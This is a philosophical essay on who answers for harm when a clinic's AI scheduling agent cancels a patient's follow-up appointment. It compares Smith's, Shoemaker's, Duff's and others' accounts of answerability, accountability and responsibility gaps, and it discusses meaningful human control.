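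The three parties in the clinic case therefore have different things to answer for. The clinic had taken on the patient's care, the supervisor had to review what the agent did, and the developer had to supply a reasonably safe product. If the clinic never assigned anyone to check cancellations, no employee has to answer for failing to check them, but the clinic has to answer for leaving the job unassigned.

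### Three claims in one demand

"You owe me an explanation" combines three claims that people often run together:

1. The question makes sense, because the person had reasons that they could give.
2. The person asking has the standing to ask, because the matter is their business.
3. The person asked is obliged to reply.

Smith's test concerns only the first claim. She says "in principle" because there may be nobody in a position to make the demand. Duff's account includes the second, since he thinks a person is always answerable *to* someone. Gardner (2011), a legal philosopher replying to Duff in *Relations of Responsibility*, explains why the third needs its own argument. People who can explain themselves generally want to, and Gardner thinks this always gives them some reason to do it. But they often have better reasons to keep quiet, since an explanation can add insult to injury, bore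 the listener, or get the speaker into deeper trouble.

A question can make sense even if the asker has no right to ask it, and a right to ask does not always bring a right to an answer. If a stranger asks the supervisor why they left their last job, the question makes sense but is none of the stranger's business. Police officers may have the right to question a suspect who also has the right to say nothing. At the clinic, the patient might ask why another patient who ignored the agent's messages kept his appointment. There may be a good reason, and the comparison clearly bears on her complaint, but the staff can tell her only the general rule, not his medical history. Fear of a lawsuit is a different kind of reason for silence. It may explain why the clinic's lawyers advise against replying, but it does not show that the patient has no claim to a reply.

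Gardner also distinguishes a right to an explanation from a right to require one. Under the second, the duty to explain arises only when someone demands an explanation. A patient who doesn't know that the clinic uses an AI agent will not ask about it, and may think she mixed up the date. If the clinic owes her an explanation only when she asks, it has an incentive to hide the agent, which is a good reason to think it should tell her without being asked.

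Duff and Gardner disagree about the source of standing. Duff bases it on an existing relationship, such as friendship or shared citizenship. Gardner doubts that such a relationship is always necessary, but he warns that people use unjustified demands for an account to bully others or trick them into incriminating themselves. On either view, the patient has standing to question the clinic, because she was in its care. Her standing to question the developer is less obvious, since she has no contract with the company and may never have heard of it. But the developer built a product that acts on patients, and it would be odd if only the clinics that pay for the product could ask about its effects on patients.

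Someone can have standing to ask for an explanation without having authority to judge it. In Gardner's example, a close friend can ask someone to justify how they treat their grandmother, but friendship does not give the friend authority to rule on whether the answer is adequate. A criminal court can call people to account because it has authority to apply the law to them. The patient is more like the friend. She can call the clinic's explanation weak, but she needs a court or regulator, and therefore some form of public accountability, to get a ruling on it.

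### The conduct and the outcome

The developer, the clinic and the supervisor can each answer for their own conduct, even in version 1. The developer decided which situations to test and what the agent could do without asking. The clinic decided to buy the agent, and the supervisor decided how to divide a working day among 600 actions. These decisions reflected judgments about what mattered, so all three claims in the demand for an answer are plausible. They are plausible even though nobody could predict this cancellation, because the patient is asking about choices that people did control. All three parties have good answers in version 1, but the developer has only a bad one in version 3.

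On Smith's test, however, it is hard to see how anyone in version 1 could answer for the outcome, the four-month delay, because nobody judged that this patient could do without her follow-up. If she asks, "Why did you delay my diagnosis?", the only truthful reply is that nobody knew they were delaying it, which gives no reason for the delay.

Duff reaches the opposite conclusion step by step. People who cause harm recklessly or negligently answer for the harm as well as for the risk they took. Someone who takes a justified risk of damaging a neighbour's property, and does damage it, must still answer for the damage by giving that justification. Duff then finds it hard to exempt someone who could not have foreseen the damage. That person also owes the neighbour an explanation, which is that they had no way of knowing.

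Duff considers the objection that this confuses answering a charge with answering for an action. A man accused of burglary who produces an alibi has answered the charge, but he has no burglary to answer for. "I had no way of knowing" may be like the alibi, because it gives no reasons for or against damaging anything. Duff replies that the person did damage the property, and that there was a reason not to, even though they were unaware of it. He also points out that they should apologise. Apologising for damaging something differs from regretting that it got damaged, and it need not involve admitting fault.

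The reply is convincing about someone who knocks over a vase, but less convincing about the clinic, because the agent, not a member of staff, cancelled the appointment. Duff's point about prior responsibilities helps here. A parent answers for a child's truancy. Likewise, if the clinic was responsible for seeing this patient again, it has to explain why it did not, regardless of who or what cancelled her appointment. The developer had no such responsibility towards her, so the argument does not extend to it without further support.

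What the clinic must answer for then depends largely on the duty it had taken on. If it had to *ensure* that patients got their follow-ups, it answers for the missed appointment itself. English law holds parents strictly responsible for school attendance in the same way, and a parent cannot defend herself by saying that she told the child to go and punished him for staying away. If the clinic only had to take reasonable care, it answers only for its conduct, and has nothing more to answer for once it has shown that it took such care.

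Duff's remarks on the good Samaritan suggest a middle position. The Samaritan had reason to help the injured man only once he had come across him, and had no duty to look for people in need. But a clinic has a list of the patients who are due to return, so it seems reasonable to expect it to look for those who have dropped off. A clinic that looked as carefully as anyone could ask would have fulfilled that duty, and would again have a complete answer. Anyone who thinks it should still answer for the delay has to defend answerability without fault.

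In practice, the two sides differ mainly over what the clinic should say to the patient. If the clinic answers only for its conduct, it can explain its decisions and say it is sorry this happened to her, but if it answers for the outcome, it should apologize for making her lose four months.

### Justifications, causes and explainable models

A patient who asks "Why was my appointment cancelled?" may be asking for a causal explanation, a technical explanation or a justification. A causal explanation would be that she did not reply and the agent then cancelled. A technical explanation would describe how the model produced that action, for instance by showing which parts of her record or of its instructions influenced it most. Researchers call a system explainable if people can obtain technical explanations of what it does. A justification would give the reasons for letting the agent cancel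 when a patient does not reply. A cause can form part of an excuse, as the failed steering does, but it does not justify the action.

Telling her "You didn't reply" explains what triggered the cancellation, but it justifies the cancellation only if her silence counts as a decision to give up the appointment. Scanlon distinguishes the responsibility that makes blame and similar reactions appropriate from substantive responsibility, which a person must have before what they do or fail to do can count as consenting or taking on an obligation. Her silence could count as giving up the appointment only if she had received the messages and knew what would happen if she ignored them.

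Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, gives two reasons why explainability matters. People who use an AI system need to know what they are doing, and the people affected by its use are entitled to ask them why they did it. He thinks that discussions usually neglect the second reason. His examples are a judge who cannot tell a defendant why software recommends a longer prison term and a banker who cannot tell an applicant why it recommends refusing credit, both of whom fail the people they owe an explanation. Since Coeckelbergh assumes that only humans can really give reasons, he values technical explanations only as material for a human answer.

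Coeckelbergh cites research showing that people neither give nor expect complete causal chains when they explain things to one another, but select what the listener needs. This lowers the technical standard, because the system only has to be transparent enough for a person to give that kind of explanation. Developers should ask the people affected what they want to know. The system also has to stay transparent enough until someone asks. A clinic that deletes an agent's logs after one month may be unable to give an explanation to a patient who learns of her cancer after four months.

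Suppose, though, that the supervisor reviewed a cancellation, let it stand and cannot explain why the model chose it. The supervisor can still answer for letting it stand by saying how often the agent had been wrong in trials, what they checked, and why they thought patients who wanted their appointments back would phone. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked, and they could justify doing so by its results. Coeckelbergh is right that people who use a system must be able to answer for what they do with it, but this does not mean they must always be able to explain its output.

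A good track record, however, is not always enough to justify a decision to the person it affects. The judge's software may be very accurate, which is a reason to trust it. But the prisoner wants to know what about him justifies a longer sentence, and the software's general accuracy doesn't explain that. The judge must either find reasons of their own or use a system whose grounds they can examine and adopt.

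The clinic's patient is in a similar position. A doctor had decided that she needed to come back, so cancelling the appointment required a reason relating to her. The agent's low error rate may justify the clinic's policy of letting software manage bookings, but it is not such a reason. A supervisor who knows only the error rate can therefore answer for relying on the agent, but not for the decision that this patient could wait.

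Even a perfect explanation of the agent's behavior would not include the developer's reason for releasing the agent. In version 3, the developer could have told the patient accurately why her appointment disappeared, and she still would not have known why the developer released the agent in that state.

Coeckelbergh also doubts whether society should allow automation so fast that people always ask "Why?" too late, as in high-frequency trading or some military systems. At the clinic, the number of actions can have a similar effect. A supervisor with 600 actions to review may be unable to explain a particular cancellation because they never looked at it. The patient's question should then go to whoever decided that one supervisor was enough.

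## Whether these are three kinds of responsibility or one

Suppose the patient questions the manager who decided that one supervisor was enough, gets a poor answer, and blames the manager. Shoemaker would say that the patient has moved from one kind of responsibility to another, with its own conditions. Smith would say that she is only responding more strongly to the same responsibility. Their disagreement began with Shoemaker's 2011 paper and Smith's 2012 reply. It matters for AI because, if Smith is right, nobody can consistently say that a clinic must answer for a decision but that no one could, even in principle, be to blame for it.

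### Attitudes that people cannot justify

Shoemaker first tries to show that something can be attributable to a person who is not answerable for it. One of his examples is a man who fears spiders but sincerely believes they are not dangerous. On Smith's test, the man is answerable for both the fear and the belief, since each reflects a judgment about spiders. He does not seem answerable for being irrational, because he has not judged that conflicting attitudes are worth having. Yet people criticise one another for irrationality, so Shoemaker concludes that the man's irrationality is attributable to him even though he is not answerable for it.

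Smith replies that to be responsible for irrationality is just to be responsible for the attitudes that make it up. She compares irrationality to racism. Most racists do not think of themselves as racist, so they have made no judgment in favour of being racist. They are responsible for their contempt and for refusing to hire black applicants, and it would make little sense to grant this and then ask whether they are also responsible for their racism. Smith admits in a note that the comparison is imperfect, because racial contempt is objectionable by itself, whereas the man's fear of spiders and his belief that they are harmless may each be unobjectionable. She suggests that one of the two must be mistaken, in which case he holds an attitude he can't justify. This reply seems adequate, because someone who calls him irrational is usually telling him to reconsider one of them.

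Shoemaker's other example is harder for Smith. The mother of a serial killer judges her son to be worthless and still cannot stop caring for him. Shoemaker thinks it would be pointless to ask her to justify this, because she has no reasons to give, even though her caring reveals a lot about who she is.

Smith thinks the mother probably has reasons for caring about her son. A woman who gave the boy up for adoption at birth and never saw him again would presumably not care in this way, so the mother probably takes their shared history as a reason, even if other reasons outweigh it. Shoemaker thinks the history may only cause her to care, without being her reason for caring. Smith sees no way to settle this and calls her own reply "unsatisfying".

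Hubbs (2013), in *Answerability without Answers*, defends Smith differently, by arguing against the assumption that a demand for reasons makes sense only if the person can meet it. The philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe noticed that "Why?" can be an appropriate question even when the true reply is that there is no answer. Hubbs's example is a man who knows that nothing supports his racist attitudes but still treats people insultingly because of them. He cannot justify his attitudes, and this is what is wrong with them. This defence helps less with the mother, since it is not obvious that she needs a justification for loving her son.

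### The trouble with compulsions

Even if the mother has no reasons, Shoemaker still has to show that she is *responsible* for caring. In 2011 he held that a trait is attributable to someone if it goes to the heart of their motivations and explains their attitudes and motives in areas governed by norms. Smith objects that obsessive-compulsive disorder passes this test. A woman who constantly worries about contamination, or repeatedly checks that she has finished a task, may be unable to have normal relationships, and other people take her condition into account when they deal with her. Severe depression and Tourette syndrome would pass too. But most people do not think sufferers are responsible for having these conditions, and Smith thinks this is because they do not regard them as answerable for having them.

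Smith argues that even judgments of character presuppose answerability, and she points to how people talk. Suppose someone calls Joe a coward for not visiting Bill in hospital, then learns that Joe has severe OCD and takes it back. They would have no reason to take it back if "coward" only described what moves Joe.

The objection counts against Shoemaker's 2011 test more than against attributability. His 2015 book, as Talbert describes it, excludes behaviour that is merely compulsive and does not reflect what the person cares about or is committed to. With that restriction, Shoemaker can also explain why the speaker withdraws "coward". Smith has a similar problem, which she acknowledges in a footnote. A woman who washes her hands for the tenth time seems to judge that they might still be dirty, so she looks answerable on Smith's own test. Smith says she would try to show that such attitudes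 are not connected to the person's judgments in the right way, but she leaves that for another occasion. Both need a way to exclude compulsions, so the example does not decide between them.

A case without any disorder might work better. Luvisotto (2023), in *Two Faces of Responsibility for Beliefs*, defends attributability with Watson's example of a friend who betrays her ideals by choosing a dull, secure job over a riskier and perhaps more enriching one. Others may think her timid, but she has wronged nobody, and nobody is entitled to demand that she choose differently. Luvisotto adds that such judgments matter to people, since it hurts to be wrongly thought lazy but not to be wrongly thought a Gemini.

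Smith can accept nearly all of this. The friend had reasons for taking the job, so the question "Why did you take it?" makes sense even if the reasons are nobody else's business. The example separates judgments of character from accountability fairly well, but not from answerability.

### Carnations and affairs

Shoemaker next tries to separate answerability from accountability, using two stories about a married couple, George and Martha. In *Anniversary*, Martha hints every year at the present she would like, but George misses the hints and buys carnations, her least favourite flowers. Eventually she stops hinting and stops looking forward to the day. In *Cheating*, she finds conclusive evidence that George is having several affairs and swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker says Martha is merely disappointed in the first story, while in the second she is resentful and wants to sanction George.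 He infers that she holds George answerable for the carnations but accountable for the affairs.

Smith thinks George bears the same kind of responsibility for both failures, though the affairs are much more serious than the carnations. The carnations show that he cares little about what his wife likes, and the affairs show that he flouts the most basic demands of a marriage. Both reflect his judgments about what matters, so he is answerable for both.

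She then alters *Anniversary* so that Martha, exasperated, either gives George a tiepin every year to see how he likes it or blurts out that she doesn't like carnations and asks why he bothers. Martha is now resentful and says so, but George is the same man doing the same thing. If her reaction determined the kind of responsibility he had, he would have acquired a new kind because she lost her patience.

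Smith is right that Martha's reaction can't make this difference. Shoemaker could rely instead on the distinction between disappointing someone's hopes and violating a demand, though Smith complains that Shoemaker defines accountability sometimes by violated demands and sometimes by liability to sanctions. But that distinction concerns what George did wrong, and it doesn't show that he had to meet a further condition before Martha could fairly resent him. George is an ordinary adult who would meet any condition that either philosopher is likely to propose, so we can't tell from stories about him whether there is more than one condition.

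Smith concludes that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. Disappointment, resentment and open reproach lie on "a single continuum", and all require the person to be answerable. How strongly someone should respond depends on the seriousness of the failure, their relationship to the person, and perhaps whether they have the moral standing to criticise. Accountability is then just answerability in cases where someone has violated an obligation to others. In *Deep Responsibility*, Smith extends the account beyond morality, so that being answerable also opens people to aesthetic and epistemic responses. She allows that severe enough responses could have stricter conditions, as eternal damnation would and legal punishment might.

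### People who have one capacity and lack another

Shoemaker's later work uses people who, unlike George, seem to meet one condition but fail another. In *Responsibility*, a 2020 survey of the field, he maintains that his three kinds of responsibility depend on three capacities: having a character, weighing reasons and empathising. None of these kinds requires another. He thinks this explains why people feel ambivalent about psychopaths, who seem responsible in one way but not another.

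He also objects on moral grounds to recognising only one kind of responsibility. Theories with only one kind have tended to exclude people with various disorders from responsibility altogether, and excluded people often lose recognition, respect and emotional engagement too. This is a good reason to treat them better but weak evidence that there are three kinds, since someone who believes in only one kind can also treat them with respect.

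Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, adopts part of Shoemaker's division and offers experimental evidence. He and his collaborators gave prisoners a task that measures automatic reactions to words such as "murder". Prisoners with low psychopathy scores showed an immediate negative reaction to words for moral wrongs. Those with high scores showed a much weaker reaction or none, although they reacted normally to other unpleasant things. The reaction takes less than a second, so it is hard to fake. Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that psychopaths can state moral rules without appreciating them, and so have attributability but not accountability. He would have courts find them not guilty by reason of insanity and confine them in secure facilities.

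The experiment suggests that high scorers lack something, but it can't show that blame requires what they lack, and Talbert doubts that it does. In his review of Shoemaker's book, he points to devoted Mafiosi and slave-owners. Nobody expects anger to move them, yet it still seems appropriate. Perhaps these people have a dormant capacity for empathy that psychopaths lack, but if anger is fitting towards people who refuse to listen, it is not obvious why an inability to listen should make it unfitting. *Judgmental Alternatives, Empathy, and Moral Responsibility* (Talbert 2018) concludes that Shoemaker's requirements are less well motivated than he supposes, and that the three kinds of responsibility may therefore not be distinct in the way he hopes.

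Levy and Shoemaker reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that failing to respect someone is not always the same as *disrespecting* them, because only a person who understands a norm can flout it. Whether the psychopath is a counterexample to Smith therefore depends on whether resentment is a response to such flouting or to any callous treatment that reflects a person's judgments.

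Meyer (2016) takes a position between the two, defining all three notions in terms of answerability but allowing that their conditions can differ. Meyer uses the psychopath as a test case to argue that someone can be responsible in one way and not in another.

### Does answerability presuppose responsibility?

Smith and Shoemaker both treat answerability as a form of responsibility. Zimmerman (2016), in *Moral Responsibility and the Moral Community*, denies that responsibility consists in answerability. As he understands it, the answerability view holds that a person is responsible to someone for something if the other person can appropriately call on them to defend or justify it. He raises three problems with this view.

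One objection to Smith's view is that some wrongs do not seem to involve other people. Someone who destroys a local habitat has acted wrongly, but perhaps they did not owe it to anyone to leave the habitat alone, and the habitat cannot ask for an explanation. Smith can probably answer this objection, since she requires only that it make sense to ask the person why they did it, and here it does.

Praise is harder to explain as a demand for an answer. A lifeguard who rescues a swimmer is responsible for the rescue, but it would be strange to ask her to answer for it. Smith suggested that praise acknowledges that a person has exceeded what morality demands. Zimmerman objects that this confuses the demands of morality, which are duties, with one person's demand that another explain themselves. Smith could reply that the lifeguard would be able to give her reasons if asked, but the people who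 praise her are not asking for them.

The last and most fundamental problem is that owing an answer is different from being blameworthy. People can owe an answer *to* someone, but it makes no sense to call them "blameworthy to" someone. Owing an answer is a duty to do something now, whereas blameworthiness concerns what a person has already done. Zimmerman suggests that people owe an answer partly because they are capable of being blameworthy for the thing in question. If so, answerability presupposes responsibility and cannot explain what responsibility is. In his view, being responsible means deserving a reaction, whether or not there is anyone to react. A Robinson Crusoe who mercilessly beats his dog is blameworthy even if he has never belonged to any community.

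If Zimmerman is right, the patient can demand reasons from the clinic's managers partly because they could turn out to be blameworthy, though she need not presume that they are. On this view, the clinic could not owe her answers about a decision if its managers were incapable of being blameworthy for it. Zimmerman therefore still ties answers to the possibility of blame, despite disagreeing with Smith about what responsibility is.

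### Deserved harm

Rudy-Hiller, in *It’s (almost) all about desert*, thinks that disputes like these seem endless because philosophers are studying different things. Those whom he calls retributivists think that responsibility has to do with justifying the harm or suffering that wrongdoers deserve. Those he calls Strawsonians deny this and study resentment and similar attitudes for their own sake. (Strawson himself, he notes, was not a Strawsonian, because he linked those attitudes to a readiness to let offenders suffer.)

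Rudy-Hiller gives four reasons for thinking that resentment is not a mild punishment. People can't decide to resent someone, as they can decide to punish. They resent others out of concern for their relationships, not to cause suffering. Wishing that an offender would suffer is not itself a sanction. And adults can make demands on one another as equals, but equals have no authority to punish each other. He concludes that free will matters for deserved suffering but not for resentment, and says the same about control, though he admits that this is more controversial. He recommends splitting the subject into "retribution studies" and "interpersonal studies".

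Some philosophers will object that resentment causes suffering even if nobody intends it, for instance by making people feel guilty. Shoemaker replies in his 2020 survey that the aim of angry blame is acknowledgment and the pain is a side effect, much as sending someone back to the shop for forgotten milk wears down the car's tyres. That is plausible for a private reproach, but less so when a supervisor loses their job because of a public one.

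Rudy-Hiller's diagnosis does not settle the dispute between Smith and Shoemaker. He counts both as Strawsonians, so they can agree about desert and still disagree about how many kinds of responsibility there are. He expects only that Strawsonians will be less troubled if there are several. His distinction is more useful in the clinic case, where "blaming the supervisor" could mean that the patient resents the supervisor or that the clinic dismisses them. Dismissal needs a stronger justification, and an argument that nobody had enough control to deserve dismissal may not count against the patient's resentment.

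### Asking the clinic without blaming it

Someone persuaded by the gap argument might propose, as a compromise, that nobody can be to blame for what an AI agent does because nobody controls what it does, but that the clinic must still explain itself. This idea has a precedent in the work of the philosopher Derk Pereboom, who, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, uses "answerability" for a form of responsibility that sceptics about responsibility can more easily accept.

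Shoemaker's view allows the compromise, because it gives answerability and accountability different conditions. But his reasons for separating them do not fit the clinic's managers very well, since the people he describes as answerable but not accountable have impaired empathy, and the managers are ordinary adults. His view does allow two verdicts on one decision. A manager who worried about the patients for weeks and then chose the wrong settings may deserve disapproval for poor judgment but not anger, because she did not disregard anyone.

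The separation may matter more for the developer and the clinic, because they are organisations. Shoemaker (2019), in *Blameworthy but Unblamable*, argues that corporations have the features needed to produce blameworthy actions but lack the capacities needed to be angrily blamed. He calls this a paradox and thinks only a theory with several kinds of responsibility can dissolve it. On such a theory, a company might owe the patient an answer even if it made no sense to be angry with the company itself, as distinct from its managers.

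Smith's view rules out the compromise for any single decision. If letting the agent cancel appointments reflected the managers' judgments, they are answerable for it, and open to blame if it violated a moral norm. In version 1 they escape blame because the decision was acceptable, but that is a conclusion about their reasons, so it can't determine whether we may ask for them. On Smith's test nobody is answerable for the delay, so nobody is to blame for it either. Someone who says that no one can be blamed but that the clinic must answer is probably denying blame for the delay and demanding an answer for the decision that led to it.

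Smith thinks that to blame someone is always to demand a justification, at least implicitly. Even on her view, however, a person can in practice demand a justification without blaming anyone, as Duff's car owner does before hearing what the driver has to say. The patient is in the same position before she hears from the clinic.

The patient may also choose not to reproach the supervisor after hearing a bad answer, perhaps because the lapse was small or because she promised not to if the supervisor told her frankly what happened. Her promise doesn't determine whether the supervisor was at fault. On Smith's view, the clinic cannot offer to explain all its decisions on the understanding that, because an AI agent made the cancellation, nothing it reveals could be anyone's fault. If a manager then admits ignoring a warning about the agent, the patient has grounds for blaming that manager.

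## Which responsibility gaps remain when the kinds are separated

A manager who ignored a warning leaves no gap, because there is someone to blame. Gap arguments concern harms for which nobody has anything so bad to admit. If "responsible" has three meanings, there are three such arguments, all with the same form:

1. A harm calls for someone to be responsible for it in sense K.
2. A person is responsible for it in sense K only if they meet condition C.
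3. No one meets condition C.
4. So there is a gap in responsibility of kind K.

### The argument for each kind

Each kind of responsibility has its own condition. For attributability, what happened must express a person's values. For answerability, it must either reflect the person's judgments, as Smith thinks, or fall under a duty they had taken on, as Duff thinks. For accountability, the person must have violated a fair demand, with enough control and knowledge to be blamed. The verdict on someone's conduct can also differ from the verdict on the outcome, which here is the four-month delay.

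| Kind and object | Version 1 (due care) | Version 2 (dismissed alert) | Version 3 (known fault) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributability for conduct | All three parties, to no one's discredit | Supervisor, unless it was a whim | Developer |
| Attributability for the delay | No one, but no gap | Supervisor, if habitually careless | Developer |
| Answerability for conduct | All three parties, with good answers | All three; the supervisor's answer is bad | All three; the developer's answer is bad |
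| Answerability for the delay | Disputed: no one (Smith) or the clinic (Duff) | Supervisor, and perhaps the clinic | Developer, and perhaps the clinic |
| Accountability for conduct | No one, but no gap | Supervisor, on most views | Developer |
| Accountability for the delay | No one; a gap only if the delay calls for blame | Supervisor, if foreseeing some harm is enough | Developer |

In some cells no one is responsible, but there is no gap because premise 1 is false. The delay in version 1 does not show that anyone has bad values, but a late diagnosis does not call for anyone to have them. Careful conduct does not call for blame either.

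On the strict view of culpable ignorance, a supervisor who dismisses alerts out of habit could escape blame even in version 2. But that view would also excuse a receptionist who never opens her post, so any gap it leaves would not be specific to AI.

That leaves two doubtful cells, both about the delay in version 1. One is whether the clinic must answer for the delay, which depends on whether people can owe an answer for a harm without being at fault, as Kiener believes. The other is whether anyone should be blamed for it, which is closer to what worried Matthias and Sparrow.

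### Blame when everyone took due care

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, counts a case as a responsibility gap only if no one is to blame for what an autonomous system does and the system's autonomy is the reason. He points out that autonomy does not excuse carelessness or malice. If an engineer sends out a vehicle whose movements she can neither control nor predict, makes no effort to work out what might go wrong, and the vehicle injures bystanders, she is clearly to blame.

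Anyone who believes in responsibility gaps therefore has to hold either that a system's autonomy excuses even negligent people, which is hard to believe, or that it excuses only careful ones. If they hold the second view, they need an example of behaviour that is blameless when an autonomous system causes the damage but would be blameworthy if an ordinary machine caused it. Königs thinks nobody has specified when this happens.

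Version 1 is not an example, because nobody would be to blame either if ordinary scheduling software had lost the appointment despite everyone's care. Himmelreich's comparison with a human seems to give a different result, since a receptionist who cancelled the follow-up would have been responsible. But Königs objects that this comparison has no fixed answer, because one can always imagine one person who did the same thing culpably and another who did it innocently. For example, a receptionist might have cancelled innocently because a caller with a similar name asked her to.

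Lauwaert and Oimann (2025) argue in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* that people can be responsible for an event even if they could not control it once it had begun. Their example is a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. The driver could not steer during the seizure, but she knew she might have one, could weigh that risk against her wish to drive, and got into the car. Someone who uses a self-driving car is in a similar position. They cannot know when or where it will hit anyone, but they know, or should know, that it might.

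This is a good reply to Matthias, but it does not show that anyone is to blame in version 1. The driver with epilepsy took a risk she had no right to take, whereas every driver knows that driving can injure cyclists, and nobody blames careful drivers who injure one. Lauwaert and Oimann themselves accept that there may be a gap if the consequences were unforeseeable.

How often that happens depends on how precisely one describes the consequences. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, warns that developers may call a harm unforeseeable because the agent caused it in a novel or obscure way, and argues that this reasoning misplaces responsibility. In version 1, only the details of the cancellation were unforeseeable.

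Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, gives two reasons to think there is no gap in blame. First, not every terrible outcome calls for blame. An attentive driver who keeps to the speed limit may still kill a pedestrian who runs into the road. The second reason concerns harms that do seem to call for blame, as in war or medicine. People can leave the details to a machine and still control it in a weak sense, if they have designed the whole system, including the people in it, to respond to their reasons. Khomkhunsorn concludes that when such a system causes unacceptable harm, a designer, operator or supervisor has failed.

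The pedestrian example fits version 1 well. The argument from weak control is less convincing, since a well-designed arrangement can fail once without anyone in it being at fault. Khomkhunsorn also leaves open how to tell blameless harm from negligence. The author can stipulate that everyone in an invented case took due care, but a real clinic would have to investigate whether they did.

Judging whether anyone was at fault also requires knowing what due care is. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, discuss a comparison by the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller between AI systems and bridges. Bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being to blame, and society accepts this if the builders took every reasonable precaution. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that it is disputed whether anyone can set such standards for AI.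 If engineers set them alone, they may honestly conclude that nobody is to blame for an accident when well-informed outsiders would disagree. For similar reasons, courts have become less willing to let doctors decide by themselves what counts as medical negligence. A lax standard would make cases like version 1 look common, but the added cases would involve unrecognised fault rather than a responsibility gap.

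### What would be wrong with a gap

Königs also asks why anyone should mind if gaps do occur. One worry is that people have less reason to be careful if it is unjust to blame them, punish them or make them pay. He replies that gaps can occur only where people were careful anyway, so a careless developer gains nothing from them. He adds that it may be just to make people pay for damage they caused even if they are not to blame.

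The reply works only if others can tell careful developers from careless ones. The patient cannot see the developer's test results, and in version 3 the developer could claim that nobody could have foreseen the cancellation. That claim becomes easier to make if people believe that AI agents regularly create responsibility gaps. So the incentive to be careful depends partly on whether someone can make the developer explain what it knew.

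Sparrow raises the other worry, that killing people without anyone being responsible shows them no respect. Königs considers this a weak reason against using autonomous weapons, because saving even one life matters more than expressing respect. There are also other ways to express respect for the dead, such as monuments or a minute's silence.

Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, objects that a responsibility gap that leaves everyone unmoved makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. Much of this disagreement is about words. Königs notes that if the definition of a gap included a justified demand for responsibility, he would say that there are no gaps. Under either definition, someone who thinks version 1 contains a problem still has to say what the patient loses when there is no one to blame. Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility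 Gaps*, argues that such gaps are sometimes welcome.

### Does separating the kinds change the subject?

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, uses the three kinds to argue that AI has created no gap. He thinks that pessimists, who want to scale back or stop AI systems because of the gap, and optimists, who look for ways to bridge it, are both wrong to assume that it exists. Following Shoemaker on the three kinds, he argues that responsibility is a flexible practice that can include new kinds of machine. On his view, even when no human controlled a system, people can hold the system itself to account by imposing sanctions, correcting bad patterns it has learned and making sure it improves.

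Correcting the clinic's agent may be the most useful thing anyone can do, but it doesn't involve blaming the agent. An engineer who retrains the agent does not resent it, and a patient who hears about the retraining still has nobody to reproach. An argument that uses "accountability" to mean openness to blame in its premises must use the word in the same sense in its conclusion.

A defender of the gap could make the same complaint about separating the kinds at all. The original worry was that no one is to blame, and replying that the clinic still owes the patient an explanation does not address it. Königs likewise takes the debate to be mainly about blame. He notes that philosophers who recognise only one kind of responsibility and those who recognise several can agree that blame is at least part of it.

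The complaint is partly right. An explanation from the clinic is no substitute for a culprit, and showing that answerability survives in version 1 does not show that anyone is to blame. If version 1 has no gap in blame, this is because the delay, like the pedestrian's death, does not call for blame, and that reason does not depend on the concept of answerability.

Matthias and Sparrow were worried about blame, but they also wanted someone who could give reasons. Their arguments do not support the claim that nobody owes the victims an explanation, even though their conclusion that no one is responsible sounds as if it includes that claim. Separating the kinds of responsibility matters because someone who is excused from blame may still owe an explanation.

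Others think the vocabulary itself causes the trouble. Heinrichs (2022), in *Responsibility assignment won’t solve the moral issues of artificial intelligence*, doubts that "responsibility" is a good tool for analysing these cases and recommends more specific terms. Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, calls the concept of a responsibility gap defective and would replace it with "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

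### Four gaps with different causes

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the most detailed list of the separate gaps that the single word "responsibility" may have obscured. They distinguish four and trace each to its own causes. Their "moral accountability" is a duty to explain one's reasons, so it corresponds to answerability, not to openness to blame.

| Gap | Main causes | Proposed remedy | Corresponding kind |
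|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Many contributors and unpredictable, opaque systems give people legitimate excuses | Make sure that someone has the knowledge, skill and motivation to prevent the harm | Accountability |
| Moral accountability | Opaque models, long chains of decisions and trade secrets leave people unable to explain what they did | Make sure that users understand the system and their own part in its decisions | Answerability |
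| Public accountability | Discretion moves from officials to programmers and contractors whom the public cannot easily question | Keep officials able and motivated to explain decisions to the public | Public accountability |
| Active responsibility | Engineers, managers and users do not recognise their duties, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil them | Identify whose interests are at stake, and change training, incentives and professional culture | Duties that come with a role |

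Only two of the four gaps correspond to one of the three kinds of responsibility. Public accountability is an institutional relation, and active responsibility concerns what people should do before anything goes wrong. None of the four corresponds to attributability, although one of the examples involves it. In that example, a manager at an IT company sincerely believes that her products benefit the public and that protecting people's privacy or well-being from those products is not her job. She is unaware of a duty, and her unawareness also shows something about what she values.

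The remedies all belong to an approach called meaningful human control, which has two conditions. Tracking requires the whole system, including the people in it, to respond to the relevant people's reasons. At the clinic, a decision to cancel an appointment would have to take into account the doctor's reason for wanting to see the patient again. Tracing requires that, for each relevant action, at least one person somewhere between design and use understands what the system can and cannot do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for what the system does.

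Santoni de Sio and Mecacci apply this to the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The legal process focused on the operator in the car, who could have intervened. They argue that the company, which chose to test unfinished features on public roads, and the state authorities, which allowed the tests in order to attract technology firms, also seem partly to blame. In their view, both therefore owe the victim's relatives and the public an explanation.

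That is a case of scattered fault, where we find more people to blame as we look further up the chain. Tracing would help less in version 1, because even if the clinic had put someone in charge who knew the agent's limits well, that person could not have foreseen this cancellation and would not be to blame for it. Tracing can prevent an arrangement in which the developer knows about a danger and the supervisor cares about the patients, but no one person does both.

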